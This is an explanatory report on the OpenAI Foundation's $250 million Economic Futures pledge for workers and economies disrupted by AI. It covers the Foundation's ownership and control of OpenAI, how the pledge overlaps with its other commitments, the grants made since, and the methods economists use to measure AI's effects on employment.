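# The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million pledge for workers and economies disrupted by AI

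## What was pledged, by whom and from what money

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On May 27, 2026, the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to help workers and economies through the disruption that artificial intelligence may cause. Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba signed the announcement, *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and had joined the Foundation in March to lead its work on AI resilience, its term for preparing society for the problems that more capable AI creates. The program has three areas, titled "Understanding the shift", "Supporting the transition" and "Building economic security".

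Understanding the shift means paying for independent measurement and forecasting. Much current research estimates exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A job with high exposure won't necessarily disappear. A translator whose software drafts every page may lose the work or take on twice as many clients. Siddarth and Zaremba call such studies useful but incomplete, because the outcome also depends on how employers bundle tasks into jobs and how firms reorganize. They want more countries to have employment and wage statistics like those the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects, along with updated versions of O*NET, the US database of the tasks and skills in each occupation.

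They also want to know who gets the gains. Workers could receive them as wages, firms as margins, consumers as lower prices, governments as tax revenue, and owners of capital as rents. Much of the answer depends on the labor share, the part of national income that goes to people for working rather than to owners of capital. If the economy grew by 10% in a year but the labor share fell from 60% to 50%, total pay would drop by about 8%.

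Supporting the transition is the part of the program for displaced workers, people who lose their jobs because the work has gone. Siddarth and Zaremba list help during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance, wage insurance (which replaces part of the lost income when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job) and help applying existing experience in new roles. They concede that traditional retraining has "mixed evidence" behind it. They also plan to pay for pilots "at a meaningful scale" and for governments' capacity to run such schemes.

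Building economic security is meant for a world in which automation accelerates, a few people receive most of the gains and much less income comes from wages. Siddarth and Zaremba write that the transition measures do not suit such a world. They want to turn proposals for it into testable designs that specify who would finance them, who would run them and what evidence would show that they work. The proposals include shifting taxes from labor to capital and economic rent, which is income above what it takes to bring a resource into use, such as monopoly profit. Another is a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns pay for public spending or dividends, as in Norway and Alaska. They suggest that tax rates or dividend formulas could adjust automatically to indicators such as labor's share of income or the amount of displacement.

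The money will reach outside organizations through grants, open calls and institutional partnerships. The Foundation also plans to build its own team to do some of the work directly and help start new projects. Soni and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that recipients would include nonprofits and a wide range of other organizations. The program had no recipients on the day of the announcement, but Siddarth and Zaremba expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year". They called the $250 million "initial" but did not promise more, and they did not divide it among the three areas or set a date for spending it.

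### How a nonprofit came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity". In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger-scale research and a commercial business, and the nonprofit shrank. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings that Beaty (2026) reviewed for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million.

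OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had standing to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in control.

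The recapitalization of October 28, 2025 exchanged the old claims on the business for ordinary shares. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must by law advance a stated mission and weigh interests beyond those of its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the shareholdings at closing: about 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees, former employees and other investors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs the Foundation's board, put its stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. He argued that tying philanthropy to commerce is useful because the Foundation has more to give as the company grows.

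The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, since a 26% stake would not normally be enough. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, to create other stock that votes on directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. These powers are formally strong, although Not For Private Gain, a campaign that fought the original restructuring plan, says the Foundation is not alone in being able to remove directors. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and one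 critic, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. That is a little overstated, since the nonprofit's board did fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023. But Altman was back within days, so the episode is weak evidence that the board can enforce a decision the company opposes.

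### What the Foundation owns

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, which the newspaper obtained. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity in the company and rights to about $26.8 billion more in shares, $167 billion in all. That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It had started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The increase came from the recapitalization rather than donations, because the Foundation's claim on the business was converted into stock with a dollar value.

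The Foundation's rights to further shares are the least spendable part of the total. They take the form of a warrant, a contract that lets the holder acquire shares later at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive shares under the warrant if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, with more shares the further the price has risen past that mark. If the price rises less than that, the warrant may never produce any shares. Accountants can estimate what the warrant is worth today, but the Foundation cannot use it to pay grants.

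The Foundation's equity in OpenAI, valued at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, isn't cash. OpenAI is a private company, so the Foundation can't sell its shares on a stock exchange. The valuation comes from multiplying the share price in a recent deal by the total number of shares, most of which did not change hands. To raise money from its stake, the Foundation would have to find a buyer, borrow against the stock or receive dividends. A large sale could also lower the value of the shares it kept. Because the holding is in a single company, a 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would reduce its value by about $14 billion, 56 times the $250 million pledge.

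Some OpenAI stock does get sold, however. In August 2026 CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* described a deal in which OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation still held 26%, its stake would have been worth about $220 billion at that valuation, though any new shares issued to investors since the recapitalization will have reduced the percentage. The $7 billion equals only about 5% of the Foundation's end-2025 equity, but it would cover the $250 million pledge 28 times over. Illiquidity is therefore a poor explanation for the size of this pledge, though it is a serious obstacle to giving away tens of billions of dollars quickly.

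Selling would not end the Foundation's control either, at least under the terms California recorded, because the power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock, not its 26% stake. A public listing would make selling much easier. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing but had not decided on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

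Most large American foundations must distribute 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains. Its board decides how much it gives and when.

The California agreement obliges the company to supply the Foundation, free of charge, with the staff, AI models and technical support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This support could be worth a good deal to a program that promises "direct work" and AI simulations of whole economies, and it would not be counted in the $250 million.

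### How the pledge fits with the $25 billion and the $1 billion

The Foundation has announced three large sums since the recapitalization, and they are easy to double-count. Alongside the recapitalization, it committed $25 billion to two causes: health and curing diseases, and technical solutions to AI resilience. Taylor gave no timetable for the commitment, and OpenAI declined to provide one when The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked in January 2026.

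The Foundation set a nearer-term target on March 24, 2026, when Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year. He spread the money across four fields, including "jobs and economic impact", and gave no figure for any of them, though the headline on Beaty's article tied the entire billion to jobs. He named people to lead the work on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, but nobody for jobs, where the Foundation had only "begun engaging" with unions, economists, small business owners and others. He promised more "in the coming weeks", and the May 27 pledge came nine weeks later.

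| Program | $25 billion (October 2025) | At least $1 billion (March 2026) | $250 million (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI resilience | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jobs and economic impact | No | Yes | Yes |
| Community programs | No | Yes | No |

The sums partly overlap. Taylor said the $1 billion announced in March includes "early investments toward" the $25 billion announced in October, so some of the money is counted in both. The rest of the $1 billion, for jobs and community programs, falls outside the $25 billion. The $250 million appears to fall outside it too. In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed only two programs under the $25 billion, and Economic Futures was not one of them. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, written a week after the pledge, also treated the "Jobs and Economic Futures program" and AI resilience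 as separate programs. Adding up the three announcements gives $26.25 billion, which overstates what the Foundation has promised.

The documents do not settle whether the $1 billion includes the $250 million. The subject matches, and Zaremba's name for the program combines the March heading with the May title, so anything that Economic Futures spends before late March 2027 should count toward the $1 billion. But Siddarth and Zaremba did not mention the $1 billion or give a period for spending the $250 million. If the Foundation spent all $250 million by the March 2027 deadline, that would be a quarter of the minimum Taylor set. If it spread the money evenly over five years, only about $42 million would be spent by then, and most of the pledge would be in addition to the $1 billion.

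Soni and Seetharaman described the $250 million as "the first such commitment" from the Foundation. This is true in the sense that the Foundation had never before put a dollar figure on a program devoted entirely to AI's effects on work and incomes. In March the subject had been one item on a list. The Foundation had already committed money to other programs, however. Besides the two larger sums, it had announced $100 million in life science grants in April 2026, and in December 2025 it had given $40.5 million to community nonprofits through its People-First AI Fund, partly for economic opportunity and workforce development.

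These figures can refer to commitments, which are general promises of money; awards, which are promises to named recipients; or disbursements, which are payments. The $25 billion and the $250 million were both commitments when the Foundation announced them. The roughly $41 million that the tax filing records for 2025 consists of awards to more than 200 organizations. The most recent totals are in a December 2026 report by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026). Over the previous eight months, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars. If by "invest" Taylor meant approving grants, the Foundation met its March target almost four months early, but if he meant paying them, it had not yet met it. The report doesn't break these totals down by program, so it is unclear how much of the $250 million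 had been paid out by then.

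## What has been funded since the announcement

As of early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have announced any awards from the $250 million. None of the ten headlines on its news page in early November concerned Economic Futures, and the press does not seem to have reported any recipients since.

The Foundation may have made grants without announcing them, since its news page does not cover everything it funds. The page had no headline about RAISE US, a workforce organization that the Foundation was already backing in June. The $1 billion that the Foundation had reportedly approved by December could also include grants to economists or state agencies.

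The Foundation said it expected to announce the first initiatives "later this year", so it still has until December 31 to meet its own deadline. The only part of the program that visibly began on May 27 was a public appeal by Siddarth and Zaremba, who asked people to describe what they were seeing in their work and communities because formal research may miss it.

### The Econ Lab

The most detailed plan for any of the money is in a job advertisement, *Head of Econ Lab*, which the OpenAI Foundation posted some time after the May announcement. The lab would study the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Foundation thinks standard economic tools probably won't be adequate for this. Most economic models assume that firms need workers, so wages tend to rise as an economy accumulates machines and know-how. If machines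 could replace nearly all workers, wages might no longer rise in this way, and economists have little experience of what would happen instead.

The head of the lab would run what the Foundation calls a "portfolio of bets". These include building a field of economists who take very capable AI seriously, devising new economic frameworks, and developing "world-simulators", which model how an economy might behave. For each project, the head would choose whether to hire someone, make a grant, offer a fellowship, take on an adviser or commission outside research. The head could also close projects that weren't working and put more into those that were. Regular meetings and peer critique are supposed to keep the projects connected.

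The Foundation wants a small team with different backgrounds, for example an economist with practical experience, a growth or theory economist, and a specialist in gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over the roles that gave them leverage. It wants the team's head to have done serious work in government, industry or markets, and to be comfortable "saying no to smart, credentialed people".

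A lab that hires only people who already take transformative AI seriously may end up with few economists who expect AI's effects to be modest, even though the lab is supposed to find out which group is right. The Foundation partly guards against this risk by asking for a head who can talk honestly with both traditional economists and believers in rapid progress, but whether that is enough depends on whom the head hires.

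The advertised base salary is $300,000 to $600,000. A team of five paid $450,000 each would cost $2.25 million a year before benefits, less than 1% of the pledge, so most of the lab's spending would have to come through grants and commissioned work. That spending would mainly serve the first and third areas of the program, measurement and long-term economic security. The advertisement does not make the lab responsible for the second area, practical help for displaced workers, although the head could in principle pay for pilots.

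By November 25 the advertisement had gone from the OpenAI Foundation's careers page, which listed 14 open roles, three of them in AI Resilience and none in economics. The Foundation may have hired a head, paused the search or dropped the post. Two of the open roles were for a director of grant operations and a senior grants officer, which suggests that the Foundation was still setting up its grantmaking operation.

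### RAISE US

The Foundation's most visible support for workers since May has gone to RAISE US, a national nonprofit that helps states and employers prepare for AI's effects on jobs. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and governor of Rhode Island, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, launched it on June 25, 29 days after the pledge. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), the organization aims to raise $1 billion in multi-year commitments and had secured more than half by the launch, though it may not have received much of that money by then.

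RAISE US is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, two states with Republican governors and two with Democratic ones. Raimondo and Holcomb chose to work through states because states run most workforce programs and set business incentives that can affect whether an employer retrains people or lays them off. In Arkansas, RAISE US is supporting an AI-powered career guidance platform. In Maryland, it is helping to expand a year of paid service into fields such as healthcare, open a competitive fund for new ways of helping people change careers, and set up an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start businesses. It also plans trials of wage insurance and of short-time compensation, which pays part of workers' lost wages when an employer cuts hours instead of jobs.

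Most of the budget will pay for pilots overseen by about 15 staff members and consultants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, thought the plan to run pilots within states and learn from them was "a pretty good thing to do". Jane Oates, who ran the Labor Department's employment and training office under President Obama, was less impressed. She said states as different as Texas and Massachusetts had already found ways to raise private money and work with employers, and she doubted that Raimondo had looked into them. Both could be right, since pilots may produce useful evidence even if somebody has tried similar things before, but RAISE US will waste money if it pays to relearn what states like Texas have already learned.

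Siddarth and Zaremba promised pilots, support for wage insurance and help for the public institutions that have to run such schemes, and RAISE US is doing or planning all of these. The Foundation is one of its four "anchor partners", alongside Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. But neither The Philadelphia Inquirer nor Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* gave the size of the Foundation's contribution or connected it to the $250 million.

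The Foundation's contribution to RAISE US is unknown and could be anything from a minor grant to the largest item in the program. If the roughly 30 backers named at launch had split the $500 million equally, each would have promised about $17 million, or 7% of the Foundation's $250 million pledge. If the four anchor partners had put up half of the $500 million in equal parts, each would have promised about $63 million, or a quarter of the pledge. These are illustrations, and the real contributions could lie outside that range.

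RAISE US also has a policy lab, which will design and test new policies and take no corporate contributions. The Foundation is legally a charity, so the rule as worded would let it fund the lab, even though nearly all its wealth is stock in an AI company. RAISE US itself was not very careful about the distinction. It listed the Foundation among the "leading technology companies" backing it, and the Foundation's statement of support came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

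### City services and community nonprofits

Two other programs are related to the subject of the pledge but are not clearly part of it. On October 14, the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million partnership to help cities around the world use AI in public services. It will give between $500,000 and $2 million each to nonprofit and civil society institutions that work with city governments. If all of the money goes to grants, there will be between 25 and 100 grants. Applications closed on November 29, so probably no applicant had received money by early December.

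The projects that led to Cities Deliver give some idea of what it will fund. The Rockefeller Foundation supported a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro, dengue forecasting in Cali and a platform for engaging residents in Cape Town. These could be very good uses of AI, but they have little to do with displaced workers. Economic mobility is one of the partnership's four themes, along with public health, environmental resilience and civic engagement.

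Cities Deliver could arguably still count toward the pledge, because Siddarth and Zaremba wrote that the pledge's program would invest in governments' ability to deliver services, and that AI could speed this up around the world. But Anna Makanju, who heads the Foundation's work on civil society and philanthropy, gave its statement at the launch, so the grants probably belong to her program. The $50 million is the total for the partnership, and the OpenAI Foundation's share may be well below it.

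The People-First AI Fund is less closely connected to the pledge. The Foundation launched it in September 2025, eight months before the pledge, with $50 million for American nonprofits. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, and most of the money went to 208 community groups that December. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the remaining $9.5 million went to recipients including Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven, and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which will train local reporters to use AI tools.

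A second $50 million followed on October 1, 2026. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The grants average about $307,000, are unrestricted, and don't require recipients to use OpenAI's products. The priorities were community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Some recipients help people with money trouble. For example, JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. Others are plainly outside the pledge, such as the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable.

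The Foundation counts the $50 million second People-First round toward the $1 billion target it set in March, so counting it toward Economic Futures as well would use the same money to meet two promises. There is no sign that the Foundation has counted this round, all of Cities Deliver and a RAISE US contribution of between $17 million and $63 million toward the pledge. Doing so would let it report between $117 million and $163 million, roughly half to two-thirds of the pledge, although only the RAISE US contribution is aimed mainly at workers.

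The fund also shows how quickly the Foundation can make grants. Applications for the second round opened on June 15, and the Foundation named the winners 15 weeks later. By December 5, the Economic Futures pledge was 27 weeks old. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Foundation had already run the fund once, and an unrestricted grant to a legal aid office is much simpler than a wage insurance trial, which needs a state partner, rules on who qualifies and a comparison group. It would be understandable if the program had not funded any experiments yet, but research grants and fellowships are less complicated, so a lack of any grants at all would suggest that it had been slow to start.

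### OpenAI's own grants

OpenAI, the company, runs separate programs on the same subject, and its money doesn't count toward the Foundation's pledge. The company's programs are easy to mistake for the Foundation's. The Philadelphia Inquirer named "OpenAI" as a funder of RAISE US, while Axios named the Foundation.

On June 8, 12 days after the Foundation's announcement, OpenAI (2026) opened its Economic Research Exchange. Outside researchers propose projects on how AI affects workers, firms and the wider economy, and those OpenAI selects carry out their projects with its economic research team. The company published no budget for the scheme. Its main attraction is probably access to OpenAI's tools and data, which can show things about how people use AI that ordinary surveys can't. In return, researchers must follow the company's data rules and review processes. OpenAI named the first group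 of researchers on August 5.

The company's policy grants are small but closely related to the Foundation's third area, the sharing of AI's gains. *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company divided $1 million among 14 projects, an average of about $71,000 each, chosen from more than 400 applicants. The company is also providing up to $1 million in API credits, which are prepaid use of its AI models and probably cost it less than their face value. The projects run for six months and will report in 2027. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) notes that the American recipients came from across the political spectrum.

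Several of these projects could also have been Economic Futures grants. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could shift government revenue from wages toward profits and capital gains, and compare ways of taxing each. The Progressive Policy Institute will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would pay out when a whole occupation changes rather than when one person loses a job. The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine which workers, firms and regions in Europe receive the gains from AI. Outside economics, one grant funds work on how to respond to AI systems that improve themselves out of control, and another funds sharing information about biological risks across borders.

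One of the 14 grants went to the American Enterprise Institute for a commission on AI and the workforce that it runs with the Urban Institute. Raimondo is one of the commission's chairs, and Google also funds it. She therefore leads one organization that the Foundation supports and helps lead a project that the company supports. This isn't improper, but two apparently separate sets of recommendations may share a leader and some funding.

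In November, OpenAI also gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach up to 25,000 young people AI skills for work over 18 months. The grant amounts to £40 per person if the program reaches all 25,000.

| Payer | Sum | Recipient | Date | Link to the $250 million pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Undisclosed share of more than $500 million | RAISE US | June 2026 | Close match in purpose; no confirmed link |
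| OpenAI Foundation and Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million in total | Cities Deliver; applications closed November 29 | October 2026 | Partial match; probably a civil society program |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | People-First AI Fund, first round: 208 community groups, then health and journalism organizations | From December 2025 | None; the fund came before the pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million | People-First AI Fund, second round: 163 nonprofits | October 2026 | Counted toward the $1 billion target; weak match |
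| OpenAI (the company) | No published budget | Economic Research Exchange | June 2026 | None; company scheme |
| OpenAI (the company) | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | 14 policy projects | August 2026 | None; company money |
| OpenAI (the company) | £1 million | King's Trust | November 2026 | None; company money |

### The program's disappearance from the priority list

In March, jobs were one of the OpenAI Foundation's four priority areas. In an August recruitment post, the Foundation restated the $1 billion target but no longer listed jobs, saying the target covered areas "including" AI resilience, life sciences, and civil society and philanthropy. In late November, its careers page grouped program positions under the same three headings.

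The Foundation may simply have reorganized. In the Econ Lab advertisement, it places "the future of the economy" inside AI Resilience, next to biosecurity, model safety, cybersecurity, and children and youth. Zaremba leads AI Resilience and co-signed the pledge, so it would make sense for him to run both from one team. The Foundation also mentions "four programs" in the advertisement but names only three, which may be a sign that the change was still in progress. The August post includes the word "including", which leaves room for areas it didn't name.

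The less innocent explanation is that jobs became less important to the foundation after the initial publicity. One workstream among five is easier to neglect than a named program, which usually has its own leader and budget and whose end outsiders would notice. The staffing evidence weakly supports this explanation. The August post mentioned more than 20 vacancies and highlighted roles in Alzheimer's research, grant operations, recruitment and AI resilience, but none in economics. By late November, no economics role was open.

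The reorganization is the better supported explanation, because the Foundation describes the new arrangement in the same job advertisement that repeats the $250 million figure. The Foundation would also be unlikely to offer up to $600,000 a year for someone to lead part of this work if it were quietly dropping it. But the reorganization doesn't rule out that the work has lost priority, which would be hard to tell from outside until grants appear.

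The move may also reduce how much new money the Foundation has pledged. In early June, the $250 million still appeared to be in addition to the $25 billion for health and AI resilience. If Economic Futures is now part of AI Resilience, the Foundation could count the same $250 million toward both pledges, and workers would be getting part of the earlier pledge rather than new money. That would stretch the original wording, which promised "technical solutions" to AI resilience, a description that hardly fits wage insurance payments.

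### How to check whether the Foundation is keeping the pledge

The next deadline is December 31, 2026, by which the Foundation has said it will announce initiatives. An announcement should name the recipients and amounts, and identify Economic Futures as the source of the money. A call for proposals would meet that commitment, but the Foundation would not yet have awarded anything. If it announces a partnership with a large headline figure, that figure may include other funders' money, as it does with RAISE US.

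A running total for the program would be useful next, with awards and payments shown separately, because a three-year grant of $30 million might involve a payment of only $10 million in its first year. It should be clear whether the total includes the RAISE US contribution, and the total should exclude the People-First AI Fund, which the Foundation has already counted elsewhere. A division of the money among the three areas would also be useful. Without one, the Foundation could spend most of the $250 million on simulations and conferences and do very little for people who have lost jobs, while still meeting the literal terms of its announcement.

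The Foundation's tax filings offer a check independent of its publicity, because they must list each domestic organization to which it gives more than $5,000 in a year, with the amount and purpose. The filing for 2025 reached the press only toward the end of 2026, so the one that covers the first seven months of the pledge may not appear until late 2027. It will be less useful for tracking work that the Foundation does itself, because it would combine the Econ Lab's salaries and contracts with those of the other programs. Only the Foundation could say how much of that spending belonged to the $250 million.

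## Measuring what AI does to jobs and incomes

The pledge's first task is to improve the figures that the rest of the program depends on. Siddarth and Zaremba want countries to link their employment statistics, and task databases like O*NET, to data on place, demographic group and career stage. Averages can hide differences between these groups. For example, if the number of accountants is steady but firms have stopped hiring graduates, only figures by career stage will show it.

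The present systems are slow to pick up changes in work. O*NET updates its roughly 900 occupations in batches, so some of its task descriptions are several years old, and the US government last revised its list of occupations in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The systems are also slow to pick up jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up*. Someone who spends all day checking an AI system's output may still appear in the statistics as an office clerk.

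Better job counts would miss much of AI's value, because some of it may never reach anyone's pay. Suppose a tenant would have paid a lawyer $300 to check a lease, and a free chatbot now gives equally good advice. The tenant is $300 better off, but income figures record only the lawyer's loss. If the lawyer instead uses AI to check the lease in half the time and still charges $300, the lawyer keeps the gain as profit. If a rival then cuts the price to $150, the gain goes to the tenant. And if the lawyer's AI supplier has no close competitors, it could raise its fee until it took most of the saving as economic rent.

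The lawyer's staff might also get a raise, and the government would tax some of these incomes more heavily than others. To tell these outcomes apart, statisticians need data on wages, prices, profits and tax payments for the same firms over the same period, but they usually collect each kind of data separately. Siddarth and Zaremba add that GDP may become a worse guide to welfare if labor's share of income falls, so they want to measure what people can do and have access to, as well as what they earn.

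### Exposure scores and what they leave out

Most research on AI and jobs starts with an exposure score. Researchers take the tasks that O*NET lists for an occupation, judge whether AI could do or speed up each one, and add up the results. If AI could help with 10 of 20 equally important tasks, the occupation's exposure is 50%. The method is popular because it is cheap, covers nearly every occupation and works before AI has had any effect. But a score measures only what is technically feasible, and employers may not be using AI for those tasks. It also doesn't account for how customers respond when the work becomes cheaper.

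Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up half of a job's hours. Work that took an hour now takes 45 minutes, with 30 minutes for the unaffected tasks and 15 for the others, so labor per unit of output falls by 25%. If labor is the only cost and competition forces prices down in proportion to costs, the price also falls by 25%.

Customers then buy more. How much more depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If e is constant, sales become 0.75^(−e) times their old level. Employment is labor per unit multiplied by sales, so it becomes 0.75 × 0.75^(−e), or 0.75^(1−e), times its old level. The first column of results below shows this case. The other two assume that prices fall by half as much, or don't fall at all because firms keep the saving as profit.

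| Price elasticity of demand (e) | Employment if prices fall 25% | Employment if prices fall 12.5% | Employment if prices don't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Down 13% | Down 20% | Down 25% |
| 1 | Unchanged | Down 14% | Down 25% |
| 2 | Up 33% | Down 2% | Down 25% |

The exposure score is the same in every cell, yet employment ranges from a quarter lower to a third higher. Tax returns are probably near the top of the table, since few people would file more of them if the price fell. Custom software may be nearer the bottom, because many small firms want it but can't afford it. In the table, job losses also depend on who gets the gains. When firms keep more of the saving as profit, sales grow less and more jobs disappear.

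The formula covers only one occupation. If the elasticity is 0.5 and prices fall 25%, customers spend 13% less on the product and can spend the savings on other things, which creates work for other people. Those jobs may be in another city or need different skills, so they don't necessarily help the people who lost their jobs.

### Surveys, payroll records and usage logs

Governments track what has happened to jobs mostly by surveying people. In the United States, the Current Population Survey collects data each month from tens of thousands of households on who is working, who is looking for work and in what occupation. It covers the whole population, including people who have never had a job, but its sample contains few people from any narrow group. A researcher studying unemployed 23-year-olds with computer science degrees may find only a handful in a given month.

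Respondents also often can't know whether AI affected them. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% is about 38 people. If that share held for the whole workforce, about 5 million people would have lost jobs to AI since 2023, roughly as many as US employers normally lay off or fire every three months. A larger problem is that applicants who get no reply can't tell whether the employer gave the work to software, and they may not count being passed over as losing a job.

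Employer surveys count jobs by industry and come out quickly, but the first figures change as late responses arrive. When the government reported 165,000 new jobs for October 2026, it also raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). The main employer survey of pay by occupation pools three years of responses, so a sudden change such as a fall in copywriters' wages would take several annual releases to appear in full.

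Payroll records are available sooner and are more detailed. ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, holds monthly records for millions of workers, so researchers can follow small groups such as young customer service agents. But these workers are all employed by ADP's customers and may differ from other workers. The records also leave out people without jobs and don't show whether an employer uses AI.

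AI companies' usage logs fill part of that gap because they show which tasks people actually give to a chatbot. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) used logs from Anthropic's Claude in place of theoretical exposure scores. But one company's logs cover only its own users, so if programmers moved from Claude to a rival product, AI use in programming would seem to fall. Logs also can't show what happened after the conversation, such as whether a law firm that drafts contracts with AI went on to hire fewer paralegals.

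Researchers can't identify AI's effect from any of these sources without a comparison, and they usually use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose employment grew by 2% in occupations exposed to AI after ChatGPT appeared and by 10% in other occupations. The estimated effect is minus 8 percentage points, assuming the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't prove that assumption, but they can check whether the groups grew at similar rates before ChatGPT appeared.

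The comparison can also exaggerate the harm. If five people leave an exposed group of 100 workers for jobs in an unexposed group of 100, the groups become 95 and 105. That is a gap of almost 10%, although nobody is out of work. The comparison would also miss any harm that fell equally on both groups.

### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used ADP's records to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady.

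The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. It estimates that employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Most of this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and layoffs contributed little. The gap was largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mainly assists workers, employment was flat or rising.

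The rise from 16% to 19% is misleading because the two figures were calculated differently. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives comparable figures of about 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so the gap grew by about four percentage points in eleven months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy, and they call their results descriptive indicators rather than estimates of cause and effect. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The results also became more sensitive to the choice of model once the researchers controlled for firms' overall hiring. Despite these serious qualifications, the gap persists across several measures of exposure and keeps widening, which makes it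 the strongest sign so far that something has gone wrong for young office workers.

### Danish employers that adopted AI

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a Danish study, makes it harder to blame AI. It surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The second survey, in late 2024, received responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The study linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly earnings and hours, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not.

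They found no effect on average earnings or hours, even among workers who used chatbots every day, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The work itself had changed more. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. A small number moved into occupations where chatbots were more useful, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'.

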